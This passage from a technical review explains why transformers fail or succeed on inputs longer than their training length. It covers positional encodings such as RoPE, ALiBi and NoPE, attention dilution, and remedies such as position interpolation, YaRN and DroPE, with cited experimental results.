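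A control experiment shows that a scheme can depend only on distance and still fail at new lengths. The experiment kept RoPE but replaced the softmax with raw scores divided by the length. With $K=2$, accuracy was 96 percent at length 16 but 7 percent at length 48. Without a softmax, the head has to bring the score of every wrong distance seen in training close to zero. It can do this by balancing the 32 pairs against one another at those distances, but the balance fails at new ones. With a softmax, the target's score only has to be well above the others.

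### ALiBi finds the neighbour but not the token before it

ALiBi is a direct test of the magnitude idea because its penalty grows linearly at any distance. Its accuracy was about 97 percent at all lengths with $K=1$, but only 11 to 13 percent with $K=2$, where attention went to the token one place back instead of two.

Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, prove that this kind of positional score can't select a token inside the sequence. For a fixed current token, the score is a straight line in the other token's position:

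$$s(t) = c_0 + c_1 t, \qquad 0\le t\le n.$$

An interior token can score higher than the first token only if $c_1>0$, and higher than the current token only if $c_1<0$, so the maximum is always at one end. This proof applies at every length, including trained ones, so ALiBi fails at $K=2$ because a single head can't represent the right preference by position, not because it fails to extrapolate.

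The proof also covers $K=1$, since the current token is nearer than its neighbour, but the head can still solve that case by using the tokens' content. The current token always matches itself, so the head can learn to give matching tokens a low score, which leaves the neighbour with the highest score. Singh and colleagues describe this suppression for RoPE at $K=1$, and ALiBi probably uses it too. In 5 percent of sequences the neighbour is the same token as the current one, so suppression also lowers the score of the right answer, which could be why accuracy stopped at 97 percent. Suppression doesn't work at $K=2$, because the neighbour can be any token and the head can't identify it by its content.

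Han and colleagues got a different result for $K=1$. Their one-layer, one-head ALiBi model was right only 18 percent of the time at length 60, and it had not learned the task well at trained lengths either. With two layers and four heads, accuracy rose to 100 percent. The slope may explain the disagreement. Under the rule Press and colleagues proposed, a single head gets a slope of 1/256, while the steepest of four heads gets 1/4. With a slope of 1/256, a token 10 places back loses only 4 percent of its weight, so the head hardly favours nearby tokens. Neither group reports a test of this.

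A magnitude code extends perfectly to new lengths, but in attention a linear readout of distance can only rank tokens from near to far. To pick out a particular distance $K$, the attention score must peak there. A squared term such as $-(\delta-K)^2$ would provide that peak, as in the earlier comparison of character count and line width. Rotary encoding instead builds its peak by summing sinusoids. A second ALiBi layer could also help, with each layer moving every token's content by one place.

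The T5 bias can place its peak at any trained distance because each short distance has its own number. In the copying task, however, its accuracy fell from 100 to 44 percent as length increased. In the version that Singh and colleagues used, all far distances share one bucket, so every extra token gets the same score. With the usual 32 buckets, training on lengths up to 16 would also leave the buckets for distances above 15 untrained, like the later rows of a position table.

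### Attention dilution

A head can prefer the right token at every length and still give it less and less weight. Suppose the target has score $\phi(K)$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{\phi(K)}$ gives the target's weight in a sequence of length $L$:

$$a_\star(L) = \frac{e^{\phi(K)}}{\sum_\delta e^{\phi(\delta)}} = \frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,\bar r_L}.$$

Here $\bar r_L$ is the average of $e^{\phi(\delta)-\phi(K)}$ over the other $L-1$ tokens. Each added token puts another positive term in the denominator, so the target's weight $a_\star$ must fall, an effect called attention dilution. If $\bar r_L$ stays about the same, $1/a_\star$ grows linearly with length.

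For RoPE with $K=2$, Singh and colleagues fitted the line

$$\frac{1}{a_\star} \approx 1.06 + 0.0067\,(L-1).$$

It gives a weight of 0.86 at length 16 and 0.73 at length 48, compared with measured values of 0.83 and 0.69. If the same line held at length 1,000, the weight would be 0.13.

When the head puts less weight on the target, wrong tokens contribute more to its output. Accuracy falls later than the weight does, and with $K=2$ it was still perfect at a weight of 0.69. With $K=1$ at length 48, the fitted average weight was about 0.54 and accuracy was 83 percent.

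The average weight alone doesn't determine accuracy, because scores also depend on which tokens appear. If the rest of the weight were spread evenly over random tokens, each of the 20 possible answers would get a similar share of it, and the target would still score highest. In some sequences, though, a few wrong tokens, perhaps copies of the same one, can together outweigh the target, and longer sequences provide more opportunities for this.

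The weight falls more slowly when the peak is sharper. In single runs with $K=2$, the slope of the fitted line was 0.017 for a head of width 32, 0.007 for width 64 and 0.0004 for width 128. Wider heads have more rotary pairs and can form a narrower peak. Splitting a width of 64 among four heads had the opposite effect, lowering the highest attention weight at length 48 from 0.69 to 0.30. Dilution affects any softmax head whose scores stay within a fixed range while the number of tokens grows, so it is not specific to RoPE or even to position.

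### Which targets a single head can follow

Relative schemes suit tasks that copy from a fixed distance. Han and colleagues ask more generally which combinations of encoding and task can carry over to longer sequences. They fit only the positional scores of one attention head on lengths up to 20, apply the same scores to a longer sequence, and measure the share of new positions, $\alpha_L$, where the highest score falls on the right token. Computing $\alpha_L$ doesn't require training a transformer, but the result depends on the fitting method, because several sets of scores may be correct up to length 20 and differ beyond it.

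Their main theorem concerns relative schemes whose score has a single highest point over all distances. At positions past that distance, the head always looks back by that many tokens. It can therefore be right at almost all new positions only if the distance to the target settles on one value and the encoding can place its peak there. With RoPE, copying from five places back meets both conditions. Copying from half a sequence back fails the first, because the required distance grows with length, from 10 in a sequence of 20 to 30 in a sequence of 60.

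The researchers then trained small transformers on lengths up to 20 and tested them on lengths up to 80. The table lists $\alpha$ and the average accuracy at length 60. They used the clamped version of the learned position table, in which all new positions reuse the last trained row.

| Encoding | Token to find | $\alpha$ | One layer, one head | Two layers, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | five back | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |
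| RoPE | one back | 1.00 | 87% | 85% |
| RoPE | half the length back | 0.00 | 10% | 14% |
| Learned table | one back | 0.00 | 8% | 8% |
| Learned table | the first token | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| ALiBi | one back | 0.00 | 18% | 100% |
| ALiBi | the first token | 0.00 | 15% | 100% |

The learned table does well when the target is the first token, because that token always uses row 0, which is trained. The head can still give it the highest score from every new position. With RoPE, the distance to the first token grows with each new position. The fitted RoPE scores picked out the first token from 80 percent of the new positions at length 30 but only 20 percent at length 60. Both figures correspond to eight positions, so the head found the first token from only a few tokens past the trained range. A place code for absolute position can carry over when the target is an absolute position that training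 covered.

Across 35 combinations of encoding and task, $\alpha$ separated the six that carried over in one-layer models from the 29 that did not. But a simple rule that predicts success for relative schemes on tasks with a fixed distance, and for absolute schemes on tasks with a fixed position, does about as well. Han and colleagues accept this and present their theory as an explanation of the rule. The theory covers only position and a single head. With more heads and layers, ALiBi and even a model without position encoding found the first token every time.

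The original transformer's sinusoids show that a periodic code doesn't carry over by itself. For any fixed distance, some choice of weights makes a sinusoidal head attend to that distance at all lengths. But when Han and colleagues fitted one to the previous token, it was right at 45 percent of the new positions at length 60 and 34 percent at length 128. A product of sinusoids at two positions contains both their difference and their sum:

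$$\cos(n\theta)\cos(t\theta) = \tfrac12\cos\big((n-t)\theta\big)+\tfrac12\cos\big((n+t)\theta\big).$$

A score that includes the second term depends on the tokens' absolute positions as well as the distance between them. RoPE never produces this term. In schemes that do, the head has to learn to cancel it, and short sequences may not require the cancellation to be exact.

### Whether a solution exists and whether training finds it

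A separate line of work starts from the task and examines whether one algorithm can solve it at all lengths. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet a condition and then compare the counts. An extended version can also refer to positions a fixed distance back and to positions that repeat with a fixed period. For example, to copy the token two places back, a program counts how often each possible token occurs at exactly that position and checks whether the count is at least one.

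Their main theorem covers transformers with learned position tables. It assumes an idealized learner that uses a measure of simplicity to choose among the solutions that fit all inputs up to length $n/2$. If the extended C-RASP can express the task, the chosen solution is also correct up to length $n$ for large enough $n$. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a richer language. That guarantee requires absolute position encodings if a program refers to fixed distances, and no position encoding otherwise.

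At first this seems to contradict the copying experiment, where a learned table failed on exactly such a program. The difference lies in two assumptions that Huang and colleagues make. The model must work when the input starts at any row of the table, and the position vectors must satisfy

$$p_i^\top M p_j = p_{i+\Delta}^\top M p_{j+\Delta}$$

for every shift $\Delta$ and every product $M$ of weight matrices that links them. The table may hold absolute positions, but the computation has to treat them as distances. A table with random values in its later rows doesn't meet this condition.

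Their experiments trained every row of the position table by starting each input at a random row. Each table had at least 150 rows, and the training inputs had at most 50 tokens. The tests used inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The models succeeded on the tasks with a known C-RASP program, such as copying a string without repeated symbols. Of 17 simple formal languages, they succeeded on the 13 that had such a program and failed on the other four. A learned table can therefore support longer inputs if training reaches all its rows.

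For some tasks, better training of the table doesn't help. Huang and colleagues prove that no solution of the required kind exists for copying arbitrary strings or adding numbers of any length. Such a solution can carry only a number of bits proportional to $\log N$ from the first half of an input to the second, where $N$ is the length of each half. But checking whether the two halves are identical requires information about all $N$ symbols. Doubling $N$ doubles that requirement but adds only a constant to the number of bits the solution can carry.

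The theory also removes dilution by assuming that attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the input length $L$. If the target's score is higher than every other by at least $\mu$, each competitor's weight relative to the target is then at most $L^{-\mu}$ instead of $e^{-\mu}$. The total for all competitors is at most $(L-1)L^{-\mu}$, which shrinks with length whenever $\mu>1$. The copying experiment used ordinary softmax attention without this scaling, so longer inputs could still dilute its heads' attention.

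The theorem doesn't say how long the training inputs must be. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give a figure for transformers without position encodings that compute at fixed precision. If two such models agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on strings of every length. One of their bounds on this length is

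$$\binom{r\ell+s}{s},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of layers in the larger model, $s$ is the number of different symbols, and $r$ depends on the precision. If $r\ell$ were 20, the bound would be 231 for two symbols but about 138 billion for 20 symbols. It is a worst-case guarantee, and practical tasks may need far less.

Singh and colleagues argue that such results leave out whether training finds the solution, which matters most in their experiment. A solution for copying from a fixed distance exists with both a learned table and RoPE, but training finds one that carries over only with RoPE. Han and colleagues see the same gap between what exists and what can be learned in their simulations. They gave the new positions random vectors and checked whether any weights would have selected the right tokens there. Such weights existed in roughly 20 to 35 percent of draws, but a learner can't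 identify them from the trained rows alone.

Altabaa and colleagues checked the predictions of seven theories against small transformers trained on input sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. C-RASP's predictions matched the results on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory's. One mismatch was a task where the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returns the symbol after it. This task is hard under C-RASP because attention in C-RASP can't depend on content, but 5 of 27 combinations of model size and encoding solved it at all tested lengths.

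No encoding was best on every task. Relative encodings worked for finding the earlier occurrence of a symbol. Sinusoids worked for retrieving the symbol at a stated position among the first 20, an absolute target like the first token in Han and colleagues' experiments. For brackets nested to any depth, only a model with no position encoding and a special starting token succeeded, in one run out of five.

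## How do the remedies for long inputs get around unseen positions?

In ordinary attention, the number of scores grows with the square of the input's length, so training on long inputs takes a lot of computation. Developers would therefore rather train a model on short inputs and use it on longer ones. To do so, they can give short training sequences the position numbers of longer ones, rescale the positions of a long input to fit the trained range, or remove the explicit position code. Most of these remedies turn extrapolation over positions into interpolation. With any of them, a longer input still divides attention among more tokens.

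### Random position numbers in training

In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) gave training tokens random positions instead of numbering them consecutively from 1. For each batch, they chose a length of up to 40, picked that many different numbers between 1 and 2,048, and sorted them. A sequence of five tokens might get the positions 112, 530, 871, 1,406 and 1,990. These numbers preserve the order of the tokens but not how many tokens lie between any two of them.

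The tests used lengths from 41 to 500, again with random positions. The table shows average accuracy at these lengths on two of the 15 tasks, for the best of 30 training runs. Guessing would score 50 percent on reversing a string and 20 percent on sorting.

| Encoding | Reversing, usual positions | Reversing, random positions | Sorting, usual positions | Sorting, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
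| Learned table | 50.7% | 52.9% | 25.9% | 99.5% |
| Sinusoids | 50.6% | 75.6% | 30.1% | 100% |
| RoPE | 51.9% | 69.9% | 30.6% | 99.6% |
| ALiBi | 62.3% | 77.1% | 38.8% | 99.6% |
| Relative encoding from Transformer-XL | 58.3% | 95.1% | 91.9% | 100% |

Over all 15 tasks, random positions raised accuracy by 12 points on average. Multiplication of binary numbers stayed near chance with every encoding.

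The learned table gained little on reversal, perhaps because each row got little training. The average training sequence had 20.5 tokens, so each of the 2,048 rows took part in about 1 percent of training steps. Sinusoids and rotations, by contrast, compute every position's code from one formula, so what a network learns at one position can carry over to the next.

At length 500 every position number still lies between 1 and 2,048, so the model interpolates. But neighbouring tokens are usually closer together than in training. About 67 percent of neighbouring pairs are at most 4 positions apart in a test sequence of 500 tokens, compared with 8 percent in a training sequence of 40. The method also requires choosing a maximum length before training.

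Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, remove that limit by using fractions. In training, each token gets a random number between 0 and 1,000, and the numbers are again in ascending order. In use, the model spreads its tokens evenly over the same interval:

$$p_i = 1000\cdot\frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\text{train}},\,n)}.$$

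In the running example, a model trained on 20 tokens receives 30. Their positions are 16.7, 50, 83.3 and so on up to 983.3, about 33 apart, compared with an average of 48 in a 20-token training sequence. An input of any length fits into the interval.

On a copying task, a model with sinusoids and random fractions was about 80 percent accurate at twice the trained length, while a model without position encodings was about 20 percent accurate at 1.5 times the trained length.

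One of Shimizu and colleagues' controls shows that covering the range in training isn't enough. With RoPE and uniformly drawn training positions, average accuracy at new lengths was 83.7 percent. Accuracy fell to zero when they drew the training positions from a bell curve around the middle but kept the test positions evenly spaced. It recovered to 81.9 percent when they spaced the test positions by the same bell curve. The typical spacing in each part of the interval therefore also has to match between training and testing.

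Accuracy still declines as inputs grow. In small language models, random fractions raised average accuracy on test questions longer than the trained window only from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, and three of the seven tasks account for the gain.

### Why rotary scores go wrong at new distances

Random positions have to be part of training from the start. Many existing models use RoPE with ordinary positions, and they fail abruptly past their trained length. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured this in Meta's LLaMA, which was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. They used perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 7 is equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On books, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's perplexity rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to more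 than 1,000 at 4,096.

The failure affects nearby information too. The model couldn't use evidence at position 2,900 to answer a question at position 3,000, although a distance of 100 was common in training. If one token at an unseen distance gets a very large score, the softmax gives it nearly all the attention and leaves almost none for the evidence.

Such scores can arise because a rotary score is a sum of waves in the distance $\delta$:

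$$a(\delta)=\sum_i \big(u_i\cos\delta\theta_i + v_i\sin\delta\theta_i\big).$$

The coefficients $u_i$ and $v_i$ depend on the two tokens. In the copying heads of the previous section, the waves all peaked at the target's distance. In other heads, large waves may cancel one another within the trained range and stop cancelling beyond it. Chen and colleagues fitted such a sum to random points at distances up to 2,048. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within that range but exceeded 8,000 outside it. Almost every fit behaved similarly unless they penalized large coefficients. The fits show that such scores are possible with RoPE, although the coefficients didn't come from a trained model.

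### Squeezing new positions into the old range

Position interpolation shrinks all distances between tokens so that they stay within the trained range. If $L$ is the trained length and $L'$ the new one, the model uses position $mL/L'$ in place of $m$. When a model goes from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, position 6,000 becomes 1,500, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. RoPE can handle fractional positions because it only multiplies them by an angle, whereas a learned position table has no row for position 1,500.25.

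The model wasn't trained on fractional distances, but they fall between whole distances that it was trained on. Chen and colleagues prove that the score at a fractional distance stays close to the straight line joining the scores at the two nearest whole distances. Their limit on the deviation from that line is about 600 times smaller than the known limit on scores at arbitrary distances. Both limits describe the worst case, so their ratio doesn't show how large typical scores are.

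The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on books.

| Method | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.20 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on long inputs, 10,000 steps | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 |
| Position interpolation, then 1,000 steps | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 |

Even without fine-tuning, interpolation kept perplexity below 20 at 8,192 tokens. It extends the usable range to 8,192 tokens, but longer inputs are still outside it.

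### Rotations that never complete a turn

Position interpolation slows all rotations by the same factor, although only some of them reach new angles on longer inputs. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts how many turns each rotary pair makes within the trained length. A pair that turns many times covers every angle during training, while a pair whose period is longer than the trained length covers only part of the circle.

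Take an attention head of width 128, which has 64 rotary pairs, with the usual base of 10,000. Suppose the model trained on 4,096 tokens and now receives 16,384. Pair $i$ has the period

$$\lambda_i = 2\pi\cdot 10{,}000^{(i-1)/64},$$

which exceeds 4,096 from pair 47 onwards. The 18 slowest pairs therefore never complete a turn in training. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, report the same count for this setting, and 32 slow pairs if the base is 500,000.

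| Pair | Period in tokens | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Turns in 16,384, unscaled | With position interpolation | With YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 652 | 2,608 | 652 | 2,608 |
| 17 | 63 | 65 | 261 | 65 | 261 |
| 33 | 628 | 6.5 | 26 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 49 | 6,283 | 0.65 | 2.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 54,410 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Without scaling, the slowest pair, which turns by at most 27 degrees in training, turns by up to 108 degrees on the longer input. Position interpolation prevents this, but it also slows pair 1 from 57 degrees per token to 14, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart.

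NTK-aware scaling, an early compromise, raises the base. This leaves the fastest pair unchanged, slows the slowest by the full factor of 4, and slows the others by intermediate factors. Some slow pairs still go beyond their trained range. Pair 49, for example, would reach 0.91 turns, compared with 0.65 in training.

YaRN sets the change for each pair from its number of turns $r$ within the trained length. With $s = L'/L$, the new angle per token is

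$$\theta' = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\theta}{s} + \gamma\,\theta,$$

where $\gamma$ is 0 for pairs with at most one turn, 1 for pairs with at least 32, and rises in a straight line between the two. These limits suit the Llama models. In the example, pairs 1 and 17 keep their speed, pair 33 runs at 38 percent of it, and pairs 49 and 64 slow by the full factor of 4.

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by $(1+0.1\ln s)^2$, which is 1.30 for $s=4$. Larger scores sharpen the softmax, which counteracts attention dilution. Peng and colleagues fitted this formula to the multipliers that gave the lowest perplexity in LLaMA models of four sizes.

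"YaRN: Efficient Context Window Extension of Large Language Models" reports that a model scaled for 128,000 tokens worked at that length after fine-tuning on segments of only 64,000, and calls this extrapolation. But a scale factor of 32 maps 128,000 tokens back to about 4,000, a range the original training had covered. The slowly rotating pairs of dimensions therefore stayed within angles covered by that training.

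### Tests of the slow-rotation explanation

If new angles in the slow pairs cause the failure, a model that never rotates those pairs should keep working. Lévy and colleagues tested this with HoPE, an encoding that rotates only the fast pairs. They trained models that differed only in position encoding, using sequences of 4,096 tokens. In the billion-parameter models, HoPE's perplexity stayed near 19 between positions 8,000 and 16,000, while the perplexity of RoPE with a base of 500,000 exceeded 450. Near the end of the trained range, both had scored between 17.2 and 17.5.

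DaRoPE did as well as HoPE in the paper that introduced it. It rotates the slow pairs by a number between 0 and the trained length, which the model computes from each token's content. Neither method needs to know the new length in advance. Both keep the slow pairs within their trained range, and the fast pairs already covered every angle in training, so these methods too avoid extrapolation in the position code.

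Training can also favour slow rotations. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes models that learn their own rotation speeds. Their most important pair slows to about half a turn per training window. A cosine falls steadily over half a turn, so it could serve as a magnitude code for distance within the trained range. Past half a turn it would rise again, and this pair always needs interpolation on longer inputs.

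Low perplexity doesn't prove that a model uses the whole input, because recent text is often enough to predict the next token. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, compared YaRN without fine-tuning to keeping only the most recent tokens, up to the trained length. Both methods kept perplexity steady on inputs up to twice that length but failed to retrieve information from far back.

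They argue that any rescaling of a trained model must cause some damage. To keep a slow pair within its trained angles, the method has to slow it by at least the factor $s$. This changes the distance each angle represents. At a distance of 3,000 tokens, pair 49 in the example turned by 172 degrees in training but turns by only 43 after fourfold scaling. Heads that attend to matching content rely mainly on slow pairs, so their attention shifts to other tokens.

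It is less clear how much this matters without fine-tuning. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports that YaRN, when given the final length in advance, still scored well at two and four times a trained length of about 4,000 tokens on RULER, a set of retrieval and counting tasks. Ordinary RoPE's scores fell to almost zero as soon as inputs exceeded the trained length.

### What the causal mask reveals about position

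A model without position encodings (NoPE) has no rotations to rescale, but it can still infer position from the causal mask, the rule that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose the first token carries a mark that no other token has, and a head spreads its attention evenly. Token $n$ then receives $1/n$ of the mark, which is 0.1 at position 10 and 0.001 at position 1,000. This signal is a magnitude code because it keeps falling as the position increases, but it soon becomes almost flat. It also requires tokens that differ, since Gelberg and colleagues prove that a NoPE model gives the same output at every position when all its input tokens are identical.

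*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) compares two further signals of position available in ordinary text. The first is the size of a head's output, which could show the position because an average of $n$ unrelated vectors gets shorter as $n$ grows. The second is the direction of the output, which is similar at nearby tokens because the head averages almost the same vectors there.

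Training affects whether these signals are monotone. The size of the vectors tended to fall steadily with position in untrained models, but it did not do so reliably in trained ones, and in one example the last layer reversed the order. Training disrupted the similarity signal less. Zuo and colleagues measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one. At the output of the first attention layer, this was true in 97 to 100 percent of cases in untrained models and 76 to 99 percent in trained ones, compared with about 50 percent by chance. However, their inputs had at most 22 tokens.

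Longer inputs weaken the similarity signal. If a head averages unrelated vectors evenly, the cosine similarity between its outputs at positions $n$ and $n-d$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{n}}.$$

For tokens 10 places apart, the similarity between outputs is 0.71 at position 20 but 0.995 at position 1,000. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, confirmed the effect in untrained models, where outputs far into a long sequence were too similar to tell most distances apart.

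### Position probes past the training length

Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues (2025), in *SWAN-GPT*, trained a NoPE model on sequences of 1,024 tokens and then ran it on sequences of 2,048. They fitted probes to predict each token's position from the model's internal vectors, each probe on a different range of positions. The probes stayed accurate outside their own ranges up to position 1,024, but all of them failed beyond it, regardless of where their own ranges ended.

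Within the trained range, the position signal has a property expected of a magnitude code, since a readout fitted to one part also works on the rest. All the probes failed at the same place, so the likely cause is a change in the model's own signal once the input exceeds 1,024 tokens. Within the trained range, heads in the sixth layer attended most to the nearest tokens, but at position 1,536 they attended about equally to all of the preceding 256. The model's prediction error also rose sharply beyond 1,024 tokens.

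*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) suggests that even an implicit code can be interpolated. It reports that NoPE models whose attention covers only a window of recent tokens also develop position vectors, which take values not seen in training when the input is longer. It proposes widening the attention window in proportion to the input length and rescaling the attention scores.

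### Local positions and global attention without positions

In SWAN-GPT, one layer in four is global and attends to the whole input without position encodings. The other three are local. They use RoPE but attend only to the last 512 tokens, so a longer input never gives them a distance between tokens that they weren't trained on. When Puvvada and colleagues fitted probes to this model, they found little information about absolute position anywhere in it, inside or outside the trained range. They conclude that the global layers don't need to track position because the local layers are there.

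Dawes and colleagues found that the global layers still receive information about relative position. A layer that averages evenly over a window of $w$ tokens produces outputs with a similarity of

$$\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{w}\right)$$

at distance $d$. With a window of 128, tokens 10 places apart have a similarity of 0.92 at position 200 and at position 100,000. In trained models with up to 350 million parameters, the global layers learned to use this signal and favoured recent tokens. In the simplified formula the signal falls steadily within the window and is zero beyond it. The global layers would then have to find distant tokens by content, with no long-range position code that could leave its trained range.

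Puvvada and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters on 8,000-token sequences and tested them on RULER.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 53.5 | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| SWAN-GPT | 52.4 | 45.8 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 24.4 | 14.0 |

SWAN-GPT avoids the collapse, but its score falls by almost three quarters between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. Attention dilution in the global layers probably contributes to this drop. In a version trained on sequences of about 1,000 tokens, the researchers multiplied the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the success rate at finding a planted sentence from 0.5 to 90.7 percent. They chose the curve for this factor by measuring which values worked best on documents of 32,000 tokens, so this part of the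 method relied on long texts.

*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design. Its small models, trained on inputs of 768 tokens, found a passkey hidden in 16,000 tokens at least 99 percent of the time, compared with at most 42 percent for YaRN.

### Dropping the encodings after pretraining

NoPE models usually learn more slowly than RoPE models. Gelberg and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when all token vectors are small and similar. Without position encodings, each head then spreads its attention almost evenly, and the gradients that could make it favour particular positions are weak. From the first training step, RoPE lets heads prefer certain distances between tokens.

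DroPE uses RoPE only while it helps. In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE, then on another 2 billion at the same input length after the rotations were removed from every layer. Its perplexity matched that of a model that kept RoPE throughout. The table shows how often the models retrieved planted facts from inputs twice as long as those in training.

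| Model | One fact among several | Several facts, each with its own key | Several facts under one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 0.5% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 19.4% | 21.1% | 16.5% |
| NoPE from the start | 36.2% | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| Local RoPE layers and global NoPE layers | 25.6% | 5.2% | 20.6% |
| DroPE | 41.6% | 28.0% | 23.3% |

The method also works on pretrained models. Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained the model on 20 billion more tokens. It then averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 21.9 for NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 for YaRN, both without long-input training.

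DroPE is the remedy most plausibly described as real extrapolation, since it neither rescales positions nor trains on longer inputs. But the causal mask remains, so the model could still develop the fragile position signal that failed in the pure NoPE model. Other results for NoPE on long inputs are poor. In the comparison by Lévy and colleagues, the billion-parameter NoPE model had a perplexity of 21.0 within the trained range, and far beyond that range it did even worse than RoPE with the larger base. Position probes on a DroPE model would show whether the early training with RoPE leads to a more durable signal or to heads that depend less on position.

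The Allen Institute for AI used DroPE in a released model with 7 billion parameters (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Olmo Hybrid*). On RULER at 64,000 tokens, the model scored 85.0 with DroPE and 76.9 with YaRN. At 4,000 tokens, YaRN was slightly ahead, 92.8 to 92.2. Both versions had first trained on 100 billion tokens of long-context data, so the comparison shows which method makes better use of such training and doesn't measure extrapolation.

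### New distances inside a familiar window

A model can fail on a new distance even when all positions and angles appeared in training. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept every input at 256 tokens. The model had to remember the 10 tokens before one marker and reproduce them after a second marker. The delay between the markers was 15 to 25 tokens in training, and the tests used shorter and longer delays.

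With RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE, the model was highly accurate at the trained delays. At other delays, RoPE did worst and NoPE best. New rotation angles can't explain this, because the heads had computed scores at every distance within the 256 tokens throughout training. But training had never required the model to copy from those distances. In the copying task in the previous section, the distance was fixed, so a head's preference for that distance was enough. Here the distance varies, and the model has to locate the remembered tokens. Nevermann and Gros suspect that the difficulty lies in judging the distance back to the earlier marker.

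Position interpolation and random fractions both bring unseen positions into a familiar range, but this task has no unseen positions. Training on delays of 0–50 tokens instead of 0–5 helped the models handle more unseen delays, but the gain was small relative to the wider training range. NoPE's advantage depended on model size, since small NoPE models struggled even at trained delays. The main results come from the best of five runs, although the runs differed little.

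### What current long-context models use

Many recent models combine global attention with layers that need less compute, as SWAN-GPT does. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, list Gemma 4 and MiMo-V2 as examples that use sliding windows. Qwen 3.5, Kimi K3 and Olmo Hybrid instead use linear attention, which keeps a running memory of fixed size. In the gated versions, older content gradually fades from this memory, so recent tokens count for more without an explicit position code. DeepSeek-V4 combines layers that compress earlier tokens to different degrees.

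Developers have also begun to remove rotations from the global layers. Dawes and colleagues trace a shift from full RoPE in Gemma 2, through a version in Qwen3-Next that rotates only some of the pairs, to NoPE in Kimi K3. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 therefore has no rotations to rescale when its window grows. The model is advertised with a million-token window, but its technical report supports this with benchmark scores and gives no measurements of how attention behaves at that length.

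Liu and colleagues compared such designs in models with up to a billion parameters, first trained on inputs of 4,000 tokens. In a model with both RoPE and NoPE attention, they limited the RoPE part to the most recent 4,000 tokens and scaled up the NoPE scores with the logarithm of the length. This worked much better on long inputs than a form of NTK scaling that adapts to the current length. In most cases the best mixture had three RoPE heads for every NoPE head.

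Sliding-window models did better than linear-attention models on lengths they had not been trained on, but worse after further training on 32,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this reversal to the short windows, which seem to keep the model from learning to use distant text. Wider windows reduced the problem. A developer who can train on long inputs may therefore prefer a design that extrapolates less well.

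## Can transformers count past the largest count they were trained on?

A model can handle all the positions in a long input and still fail because the answer is a larger number than any in training. Counting is the simplest case. If a network has learned to count up to 20 copies of a word, a text with 30 copies requires it to represent a count it hasn't seen and usually to output a new answer. Recurrent networks and transformers count differently, and large counts are harder to tell apart in a transformer.

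### Adding a step and taking an average

The running memory of an LSTM is called the cell state. In simplified form, its value after token $t$ is

$$s_t = f\,s_{t-1} + a\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is 1 for a token to be counted and 0 for any other, $a$ is a learned step, and the forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old state remains. If $f$ is 1, the state after $c$ matching tokens is $ac$. This is a straight magnitude code with no upper limit, and the thirtieth copy adds as much as the first.

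In practice the forget gate is a sigmoid, which stays below 1. If every token matches, the state after $c$ tokens is then $a(1-f^c)/(1-f)$. With $f=0.99$, it is $39.5a$ after 50 tokens and $63.4a$ after 100. With $f=0.999$, it is $48.8a$ and $95.2a$. The LSTM also passes its state through a tanh at the output, which flattens large values unless the step is small. Both errors are hard to notice on short training sequences, which may be why the LSTM that Trask and colleagues trained on series of 10 images was so far off after 1,000.

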